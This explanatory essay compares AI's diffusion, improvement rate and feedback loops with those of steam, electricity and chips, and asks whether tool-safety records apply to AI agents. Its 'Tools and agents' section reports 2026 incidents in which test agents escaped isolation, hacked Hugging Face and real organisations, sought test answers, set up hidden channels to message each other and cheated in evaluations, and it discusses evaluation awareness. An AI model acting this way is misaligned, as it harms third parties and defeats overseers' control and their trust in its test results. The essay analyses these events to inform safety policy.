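But the starting points are debatable. If we count from 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, generative AI took five years to reach 55% of adults. That almost erases its lead over the internet, since the Pew Research Center found about half of American adults online in 2000, five years after the internet's starting point in the table. Moving the personal computer's start back to the hobbyist machines of 1975 would instead widen AI's lead over it, because the personal computer would then have taken nine years to reach 20%.

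AI was also easier to start using than the early internet, but that is weak evidence of how fast organisations change. An early internet user had to buy a computer and pay for a slow connection, while most people who tried ChatGPT already owned everything they needed. Narayanan and Kapoor call this instant availability "deployment" and distinguish it from diffusion. They think it has made diffusion only slightly faster, though they give no estimate.

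Narayanan and Kapoor are right to dismiss a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, far faster than Netflix or Facebook. Netflix charged a subscription, and Facebook was of little use until a person's friends had joined. Two months is also too short for anyone to reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor added that ChatGPT's growth had slowed, as it had only 200 million users a year later. Growth then sped up again, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

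Adoption of generative AI looks much smaller when measured by hours of use than by number of users. Narayanan notes that when 40% of American adults were using it, it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Averaged over all workers, that is between 12 and 84 minutes in a 40-hour week. The user count includes people who ask a chatbot for a single recipe as well as programmers whose jobs have changed because they use it all day.

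The share of working hours that involve generative AI is rising quickly too. Bick and colleagues estimated it at 4.1% in November 2024 and 5.7% in August 2025. This measure will also become less useful as agents improve, because a worker might spend two minutes giving an agent a task that it then works on all night.

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in the autumn of 2023 to almost 10% in the summer of 2025. When the bureau later asked about AI in any business function, the share jumped to roughly 17%. Most of that jump came from the new wording. A firm can now answer yes whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or the whole business has been rebuilt around AI.

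None of these surveys directly measures reorganisation, which was the slow part of electrification. A survey in 1900 that recorded only whether factories had an electric motor would have missed it too. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found the same gap between arrival and use. Poor countries have been getting new technologies sooner and sooner after rich ones, but they have fallen further behind in how intensively they use them. The data on AI so far rule out slow access, but they don't show whether reorganisation will take five years or forty.

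### Which lessons carry over

The history of electricity shows that replacing only one part of an old process brings small gains. Factory owners gained little when they attached an electric motor to the old shafts. A law firm that uses AI to draft contracts faster but still sends each one through the same four partners has done roughly the same thing. Similarly, the firms that gained most from computers also tended to change how they worked.

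The forty-year wait is a much weaker guide. Two of the conditions behind it are largely missing for AI, because firms don't have to demolish a working building and can buy the technology over a connection they already have. Firms probably still need to reorganise, but AI can do part of that work. The wait also seems to have been getting shorter, from about a century for steam to forty years for electricity and perhaps twenty-five for computers, although three cases can't establish a trend. A forecaster relying on this history should expect AI's largest economic effects to take years, but be much less sure that they will take decades.

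AI could cause harm quickly even if it changes the economy slowly. Thompson accepts that jobs will change gradually but thinks AI's risks in computer security and biology could justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defences, but they agree that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument on misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, which has nothing to do with how fast electrification happened.

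The range of uses also makes a general-purpose technology hard to govern with a single set of rules. The United States never had a single regulator for all uses of electricity. State commissions regulated power companies' prices, building codes covered wiring, and other rules covered machines and the workers who used them. The same language model can type up a doctor's notes or suggest a diagnosis, and a rule strict enough for diagnosis would be needlessly strict for typing. Medical regulators are better placed to distinguish these uses than a general AI agency would be.

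Regulating only the uses of AI also has a weakness, because a fault in a widely used model can affect hospitals, banks and schools at once, and none of their regulators can repair the model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 therefore sets stricter rules for riskier uses, such as screening job applicants, and places separate duties on the companies that supply general-purpose models.

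## Speed of improvement and technologies that speed up their own development

AI could spread slowly through the economy and still improve much faster than steam or electricity did. Rates of improvement are hard to compare because engineers measure each technology differently. The table converts each trend into an annual growth rate and a doubling time. For prices, doubling means getting twice as much for the same money.

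| Technology | Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines, 1712–1840 | Water lifted per bushel of coal | 1.02× | 30 years |
| Solar panels, 1976–2019 | Watts of panel per dollar | 1.14× | 5 years |
| Computer chips, 1971–2021 | Transistors on one chip | 1.4× | 2 years |
| Gene sequencing, 2001–2022 | Human genomes per dollar | 1.8× | 14 months |
| AI chips, since 2024 | Computing power sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
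| AI algorithms | Compute saved in reaching a given capability | 6× | 5 months |
| AI agents, since 2024 | Length of task they can complete | 8× | 4 months |

The older figures are rough. Thomas Newcomen's early steam engines lifted about 5 million pounds of water one foot per bushel of coal, and the best Cornish mine engines of about 1840 lifted about 100 million. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors, while a 2021 Apple chip had 57 billion. Our World in Data puts the inflation-adjusted price of solar panels at $106 per watt in 1976 and 38 cents in 2019. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022.

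The sixfold figure for algorithms comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To estimate how much capability extra compute adds, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama, each trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. They attributed the rest of the leading models' improvement to better algorithms and data. Using one Llama family, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell fourfold a year, and using another, twentyfold. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no algorithmic progress, to 50.

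The choice of task also affects the estimate. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months, which is close to the long-run pace of improvement in gene sequencing. It also found that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, so doubling both compute and algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as quadrupling compute.

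The chip figure measures a quantity sold, so it is fairer to compare it with sales of solar panels, which have doubled about every three years since 2010. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that growth in new computing capacity has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, largely because of newer chips, but expects that growth to slow too.

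METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures task length by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and finding the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Ho and colleagues cite its finding that the time this length takes to double may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One likely reason is that testers can easily pay people to attempt a two-hour task but not hundreds of month-long tasks.

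Test scores don't have a doubling time because they stop at 100%. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. In Ho and colleagues' statistical model, steady improvement makes scores follow an S-curve, which is steepest in the middle. The jump therefore shows that AI became very good at these problems in 14 months, but not that progress accelerated.

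On these figures, AI has improved faster than the older technologies, though gene sequencing once came close. Between late 2007 and early 2012, the cost of sequencing a genome fell from about $7 million to under $8,000, roughly fivefold a year, as laboratories switched to a new kind of machine. Once they had switched, the decline slowed. A forecaster who extends AI's present rate for a decade must assume that researchers will keep finding new methods of similar value.

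### Sudden jumps

A technology can improve quickly without sudden jumps. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts, the research group led by Katja Grace, looked for past technologies that had jumped ahead of their own trends. The group measured each jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. If the record length for ships had been growing by one metre a year, a ship 100 metres longer than the last record holder would be a jump of about 100 years.

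Across 37 trends, the researchers found ten events that clearly made more than a century of progress at once, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, a superconductor discovered in 1987, the George Washington Bridge and the steamship Great Eastern. Four of the ten were faster ways to cross the Atlantic: two telegraph cables, an aircraft and a missile.

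Finding ten jumps in 37 trends is good evidence that large jumps happen, but it is a poor guide to how often to expect one because the researchers were looking for jumps. They asked for suggestions and investigated events that seemed promising, which is a form of selecting on the outcome. A random sample of technologies would probably contain fewer jumps.

Whether progress appears to jump also depends on the measure. AI Impacts calculated that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per kilogram, but it found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar. The bridge and the steamship were single projects whose backers paid for something far bigger than usual. An AI company could produce a similar jump by spending a hundred times more than its rivals on one training run.

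The arrival of "thinking" models was a much smaller break. Ho and colleagues found that a forecaster who had extended the trend from September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the next year's models.

### Engines, lathes and chips

Some earlier technologies also helped to produce more or better versions of themselves. In 1712 Newcomen's first successful engine pumped water out of a coal mine near Dudley, in the English Midlands. Drained mines could go deeper and supply more coal, which fuelled more engines. But men still cut the coal with picks, and as late as 1913 machines cut only about 8% of British coal. By then the mines employed more than a million people, and each miner produced about as much coal in a year as in the mid-nineteenth century. The industry grew by hiring, so the supply of labour limited this feedback loop.

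Machine tools contributed more directly to their own improvement. Around 1800 the English engineer Henry Maudslay built a lathe that cut accurate screws. A screw also guides the cutting tool of a lathe, so better screws made better lathes, which cut better screws. Skilled workers still had to design each machine, set it up and scrape its flat surfaces true by hand. Toolmaking became far more precise over the century, but better lathes did not shorten the years an apprentice needed to learn the trade.

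The closest precedent for AI is the use of computers to design chips. Intel's engineers drew the layout of their first microprocessor by hand in 1971. Software later took over most of this work, and today nobody could place billions of transistors without it. Each generation of computers therefore helped design the next, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, no faster than before.

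Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) explain part of the reason in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They calculated that keeping up the two-year doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Better software and more people only offset the growing difficulty of the problem. Materials and equipment also limited progress, since a leading chip factory costs more than $10 billion and takes years to build.

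### When does a loop speed up?

Economists use a simple equation to work out whether a loop of this kind will accelerate:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is efficiency, which for AI means the capability developers get from a given amount of compute. R is research effort, and c is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 52%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29% unless research effort rises.

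Suppose that AI does all the research and that research effort, R, rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ exceeds β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows down if β is larger.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the combined exponent is 0.1, so the growth rate rises by 7% with each doubling of efficiency. If β is 0.8 instead, the exponent is −0.2 and the growth rate falls by 13% with each doubling. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

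| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 11.2 months | 13.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 9.1 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten doublings | 7.5 years | 20 years |

In the left column, the doublings shorten so regularly that infinitely many would fit into about 15 years. That can't happen, so some limit outside the equation would have to stop the process first. In the right column, AI does all its own research and progress still slows down, so fully automating research is not enough to produce runaway growth.

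A shortage of compute can have the same effect as a high β. If labour and computer experiments matter equally to research, and the compute for experiments is fixed, research effort rises only with the square root of A. This halves λ's contribution to the exponent. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the exponent becomes 0.3 − 0.5, or −0.2, which moves the case from the left column to the right. Better algorithms might ease this limit by making some experiments cheaper, but a developer can't always learn how a large model will behave by training a small one.

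The equation also shows why the history of chips is an uncertain guide. Each year, research effort on chips grew by about 7% while the number of transistors grew by about 40%. Growth stays steady only if rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, so β must have been roughly a fifth of λ. If computers had supplied all the research, chip progress should have accelerated sharply. It didn't, because computers did only part of the work and companies had to hire people for the rest. The steady two-year doubling therefore depended partly on the need for human researchers, which AI may remove.

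Nobody has a reliable estimate of β for AI. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole American economy imply that β is about three times λ, so estimates for other fields do little to narrow the range of plausible values for AI.

### How much research does AI already do?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, agents' total running time was lower than the total time people worked. But running time is a poor measure of R, since an agent can spend a night on an experiment from which nobody learns anything. People still chose the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

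OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, and if they learned to pick more suitable ones, the success rate would have risen even if the models had not improved.

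The variation in agents' success across tasks matters more for the feedback loop than their average success rate. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. As agents take over the easier work, people spend more of their time on the remaining tasks, which limit how fast development can go. Coal mining had the same problem when engines could pump water out of mines but couldn't cut the coal.

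METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up on one index of capability was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

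This is the most direct evidence of a loop so far, and it surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The evidence is weakest on what caused the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Progress has also accelerated before without a loop. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models began improving almost twice as fast around April 2024, when AI did far less research. But their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so that earlier change is uncertain too.

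### From faster research to an explosion

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study, estimates what it would take to double the pace of AI progress in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Algorithms depend on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

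Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits, but people are poor judges of this. Earlier in 2026, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, partly for this reason and partly for the survey's sample size and framing.

Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, and a simple extrapolation of her figures leads to superintelligence within a year. The same figures can support caution, because ten times the labour produced only twice the progress. The futurist Ramez Naam argues from diminishing returns that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In September, before METR published its estimate, Naam (2026) also held in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. That claim now looks weaker, but his argument about diminishing returns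 doesn't depend on it.

Even if METR is right about the doubling and its cause, λ may be smaller than β. While agents are taking over work from people, research effort can grow much faster than efficiency, because each new model does tasks that earlier ones couldn't. That boost ends when agents have taken over all the human tasks, a point no laboratory has reached. From then on, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how λ compares with β.

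Compute is the main material limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. This supports the case for a strong feedback loop, since agents can write algorithms. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. OpenAI expects that compute may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks disappear. Chip production is growing quickly by the standards of any earlier industry, but it depends on factories, power stations and people, which research agents can't copy the way they copy software.

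Well-informed people still reach very different conclusions. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer, and rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason Patel's forecast changed. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

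Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for Patel's argument. Checking a formal proof takes little computing power, so a system can try thousands of approaches and learn which ones worked. Some AI research is similar, such as making a program run faster. But finding out whether a new training method works in a very large model can take weeks and cost millions of dollars. Patel's forecast is therefore more convincing for work that is easy to check than for work that needs large experiments.

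The next few years should help show which view is right. If model improvement keeps accelerating while chip production grows no faster than it does now, compute limits progress less than Erdil's date suggests. If progress instead settles at a new steady pace, AI will have followed the same pattern as chips, but faster.

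## Tools and agents

Some AI systems can work around a safety device, which steam engines, electric motors and computer chips could not do. The safety record of earlier technologies may therefore be a poor guide to the risks of those systems.

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent, as *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes. Many definitions require only that a system has a goal and works without supervision. A thermostat would qualify, since it keeps a room at 20°C unsupervised, and *Active Inference* (2026) argues that such definitions are too weak. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) treats agency as a matter of degree. On this view, a system has more agency if it can reach a goal without being told how, if it acts on the world directly, and if it plans far ahead.

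When judging safeguards, we can grade a system's agency by its ability to pursue a goal, choose the steps, and adapt to obstacles. The third ability is central to the philosopher Denis Walsh's account of agency. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) explains that in 2015 he defined agents as goal-directed systems that can experience their conditions as opportunities or impediments. A safeguard is a deliberate impediment. None of the three abilities requires consciousness or a self-chosen goal.

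| | Pursues a goal | Chooses the steps | Adapts to obstacles | Adapts to obstacles that people put there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, a set temperature | No, it only switches the heating on and off | Barely (it heats for longer if a window is open) | No |
| Guided missile | Yes, hitting a target | Only how to steer | Yes, it follows a target that turns | Only those its designers foresaw |
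| Guard dog | Yes, keeping strangers out | Yes, within its territory | Yes | Often (it may dig under a fence) |
| Employee | Yes, usually the employer's | Yes | Yes | Yes, and may know why the obstacle is there |
| Current AI agent | Yes, usually a user's | Yes, for hours or days | Yes, on computers | Sometimes |

The missile is the hardest to classify as a tool or an agent. Early heat-seeking missiles often chased the flares that pilots dropped. Later models can often tell a flare from an engine because engineers redesigned them. A missile in flight can't work out how to deal with a decoy its designers never considered.

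AI systems also differ greatly from one another. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) profiles four of them, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo and a Waymo car, by their autonomy, power to affect their surroundings, complexity of goals and range of tasks. AlphaGo chose moves that surprised professionals, but it could act only on a Go board. A language model in a chat window likewise has less agency than the same model with a web browser and a company's passwords.

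### Why a tool's safety record may not carry over

The argument against relying on precedents from tools has four premises:

1. Safeguards for tools earned their record against hazards that do not respond to the safeguard.
2. That record shows only how well the safeguards resist hazards of this kind.
3. An agent can respond to a safeguard that blocks its goal by trying something else.
4. Some AI systems are agents in this sense.

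It follows that the record of tools does not show that a safeguard will hold against these AI systems.

A dam that has held back a full reservoir for fifty years has already withstood most of what that reservoir can do to it, because the water presses on its whole face every day. Floods, earthquakes and ageing could still break it, but engineers can estimate those risks, and thickening the dam will not change how the water behaves. A warehouse lock that has held for fifty years has been tested only by the burglars who tried it, with the skills they had. If the owner fits a better lock, the next burglar may go through the window or bribe a guard.

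In 1790 Joseph Bramah's London lock firm put a padlock in its shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could open it without the key. Nobody did until 1851, when the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs opened it after about 51 hours of work over 16 days. The lock's 61 years without a failure had not shown that it would resist Hobbs. It was still a good lock, because few burglars could spend 51 hours trying to open it.

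Partial protection also works differently against an agent. If a machine has 100 places where a worker's hand could slip, all equally likely, putting guards over 99 of them should reduce accidents by about 99%. But locking 99 of a warehouse's 100 doors may prevent no burglaries if the burglar has time to try every door.

The first premise is too simple, because the people who use tools respond to safety measures. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had reacted to compulsory safety features by driving less carefully, though later studies mostly found that this cancelled only part of the benefit. Some hazards also respond without being agents. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic without any planning, because the resistant ones survive and multiply. Training could similarly produce AI systems that evade a safeguard, if the versions that evade it score better.

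These exceptions narrow the argument without defeating it. Road safety and antibiotics are better precedents for AI agents than dams are, because in both cases people had to keep revising safeguards as the hazard changed. Evidence about whether safeguards will work on AI agents has to come from hazards that could respond to the safeguards. Safeguards against such hazards can still work, as bank vaults usually do against burglars.

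### What AI agents did in 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models got into its hardest network in every completed run, although AISI had planted no weakness there. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The two newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

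GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Bramah's lock was safe from ordinary burglars because picking it took so long, but that kind of long effort is no longer expensive. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. The test shows that AI agents can get around fixed safeguards when people ask them to, but not that they can beat defenders who respond.

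Agents have also gone beyond what anyone asked. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on computers that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got past the isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for answers to their test. OpenAI calls these "dangerous actions that no human directed".

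These events are good evidence that an agent can respond to a safeguard. Earlier that month, agents' activity had crashed part of OpenAI's internal system. Staff blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the system, but those in charge of the repair did not realise that agents had been using it to exchange messages. By 8 July, when OpenAI says the repair was finished, agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. The engineers had treated the problem like a leak in a dam, but they needed something more like a better lock, designed to resist someone who looks for ways around it.

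Anthropic then checked its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed, and a much larger search then found no others as serious. The models had been told they had no internet access, but somebody had left a connection open by mistake. In AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5, where internet access was deliberately enabled, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

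The base rate is one in 23,501 or about one in five, depending on the reference class. The first rate comes from a larger set that covers many kinds of test, and the second from AISI's 43 runs of one model on one kind of challenge. Neither rate measures how often agents defeat a safeguard, because no working barrier separated these models from the internet.

Anthropic's newer models behave better in tests. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside that environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The comparison with burglars fails here, because nobody can reform burglars that fast. But the improvement may be smaller than it looks, because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, and there are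 signs that this affected Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

### Precedents with agency

People have long had to control others who could respond to their rules. Economists study this as the principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose work is hard to observe. Suppose a salesperson wins a contract with probability 0.8 after working hard and 0.5 after slacking, and would want £300 to make up for the hard work. A bonus b for winning the contract is large enough only if:

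(0.8 − 0.5) × b ≥ £300

The bonus must therefore be at least £1,000. If slacking still won the contract with probability 0.7, the bonus would have to be £3,000, because the result would be weaker evidence of effort.

This solution depends on the salesperson wanting money for a life outside work. An AI agent has no such life, so developers use rewards in training to change what it pursues instead of paying it to pursue something else.

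A related result applies better to AI. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer strongly rewards work it can measure, workers put less effort into work it can't. The result requires only that the employer's measure be imperfect, and AI developers' measures are. AISI found that models cheated in all its tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI found that a model's attempts to explore off-limits parts of the company's systems became more common during one training run, and that training then reinforced them.

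Employers rely on rules as well as pay. Many firms bar the person who approves a payment from also sending it, so a thief needs an accomplice. The rule works because most colleagues will refuse to help, out of honesty or fear of prison. Using one AI agent to check another would require the checker to be similarly independent. In the OpenAI incident, agents working on separate tasks shared discoveries, divided up the work and took on one another's goals. Some also questioned whether the attack was allowed, but this did not stop it.

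Corporations offer an analogy for how an AI agent might respond to a safety test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen diesel cars carried software that recognised an official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers from West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, and AI testers could similarly look for conditions that a model does not recognise as a test. Punishment is harder to copy, because Volkswagen had money to lose and managers who could go to prison, whereas a court can punish an AI agent's developer but not the agent.

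The law on animals deals with agents that no court can punish. In England, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. In 1957 a court held a circus liable after a small dog frightened a tame elephant, which knocked over a booth and injured a woman inside. The judge did not have to decide what the elephant intended. For a dog, liability depends more on whether the keeper knew that this particular animal was dangerous.

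Both rules rely on long experience of how animals behave, and elephants change very little from one generation to the next. Anthropic's test results fell from 39% to 3.1% between versions of the same model line, and a later version could be worse. A law that sorted AI models into tame and dangerous kinds would require new tests for every release.

The arrival of a more capable species is the most alarming precedent. People settled New Zealand in about 1300 and hunted all nine species of moa, a group of large flightless birds, to extinction within roughly two centuries. The settlers killed the moa for food, not out of hostility. A less capable species can therefore die out because its survival conflicts with what a more capable one is doing.

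But the moa had no influence over the people who hunted them, whereas people train AI systems and run the power stations and computers those systems need. The moa's fate becomes a good guide only if people lose this control, and it is not evidence about whether they will.

### The case for still calling AI a tool

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. People give it goals, decide what it may access and connect it to other computers. Anthropic's first account of its incidents supports this view. In that account, Anthropic found no sign of a model "pursuing a goal of its own" and blamed the incidents more on faulty test setups than on the models.

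Talk of agency can also hide the people responsible. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) describes "self-directed cyberattacks" by models that had escaped. Anthropic says a misunderstanding with a contractor left the connection open. A reader who pictures an escape may not ask who should have checked the connection. Kervin (2026), in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, stresses that nobody had told OpenAI's models not to hack another company.

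This is a fair criticism of the headlines, but it does not answer the argument about safeguards. A burglar can respond to a lock even when working for a client, so it doesn't matter who chose the goal. OpenAI's agents had also met a technical barrier, even if nobody had given them a written rule, and one noted in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized".

Anthropic revised its first account in September, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and that they were reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers edited one record to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, Mythos 5 usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still found no goal beyond the assigned task, and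 believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. That is plausible for its own cases, but OpenAI's agents got past isolation that was already in place.

Calling AI an agent doesn't have to excuse its makers. Employers are generally liable for harm that their employees do in the course of their work, even though employees make their own choices, and the circus was liable for the harm its elephant did. A developer who knows that a system can look for ways around a safeguard has less excuse for relying on a safeguard that has worked only on machines that can't.

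## Low copying costs

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, whereas a second steam engine cost nearly as much to build as the first. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in an AI agent can switch the agent off only if nobody else has a copy.

The French company Mistral trained its Large 4 model on 4,000 Nvidia chips for roughly two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). That is about 5.8 million chip-hours, which would have cost $23 million at a rental price of $4 per chip-hour, not counting salaries, data and failed experiments. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is nearly three times as large, and its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, according to the Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Anyone with a one-gigabit connection could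 download them in about twelve and a half hours and store them on a single large hard drive.

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, as with a recipe but not a loaf of bread. They also ask whether the owner can exclude people from using it. A company that keeps its model weights on its own servers can exclude others, even though the weights are non-rival. If the company publishes the weights or a thief posts them online, the company permanently loses that power, because deleting one copy leaves all the others.

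### What spreads, and at what cost

People who say that AI will spread may mean the weights, the ideas behind a model, the model's abilities or the computers that run it. The costs of spreading these are very different.

| | What it takes to obtain | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hours of downloading | Chips to run the model |
| Published ideas | Reading a paper | Researchers, data and a training run |
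| Abilities learned from another model's outputs | Many questions put to that model | A model of one's own and chips to train it |
| Compute for running a model at scale | Buying or renting chips, which are rival goods | Electricity and buildings |

The third method is distillation, in which developers train their own model to imitate a stronger model's answers, without needing its weights. 佘 (2026) recounts in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI have all accused Chinese developers of doing this. Moonshot replied that its earlier model, K3, owed its progress to a new design. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. That is weak evidence against the accusation, because Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, and the newer model would keep anything K3 had learned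 from other models.

### The argument from scarcity

Governments have controlled dangerous technology by controlling scarce materials. An AI model's weights are a file, and files are not scarce, so many people conclude that control of a model must fail once its weights have been leaked or released.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, finds that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on things inspectors could watch, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. Weapon secrets leaked, but a country that had them still needed fissile material. The Soviet Union, whose spies had obtained American designs, had to build reactors to make its own plutonium.

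Even technologies that aren't scarce can be controlled. Bacteria are cheap to grow, yet in the 1970s biologists around the world voluntarily paused some gene-splicing experiments. Vermeer credits the norms shared by a fairly small community of researchers. Someone who downloads a model may not belong to such a community, so this precedent gives more reason to hope for restraint from developers than from users.

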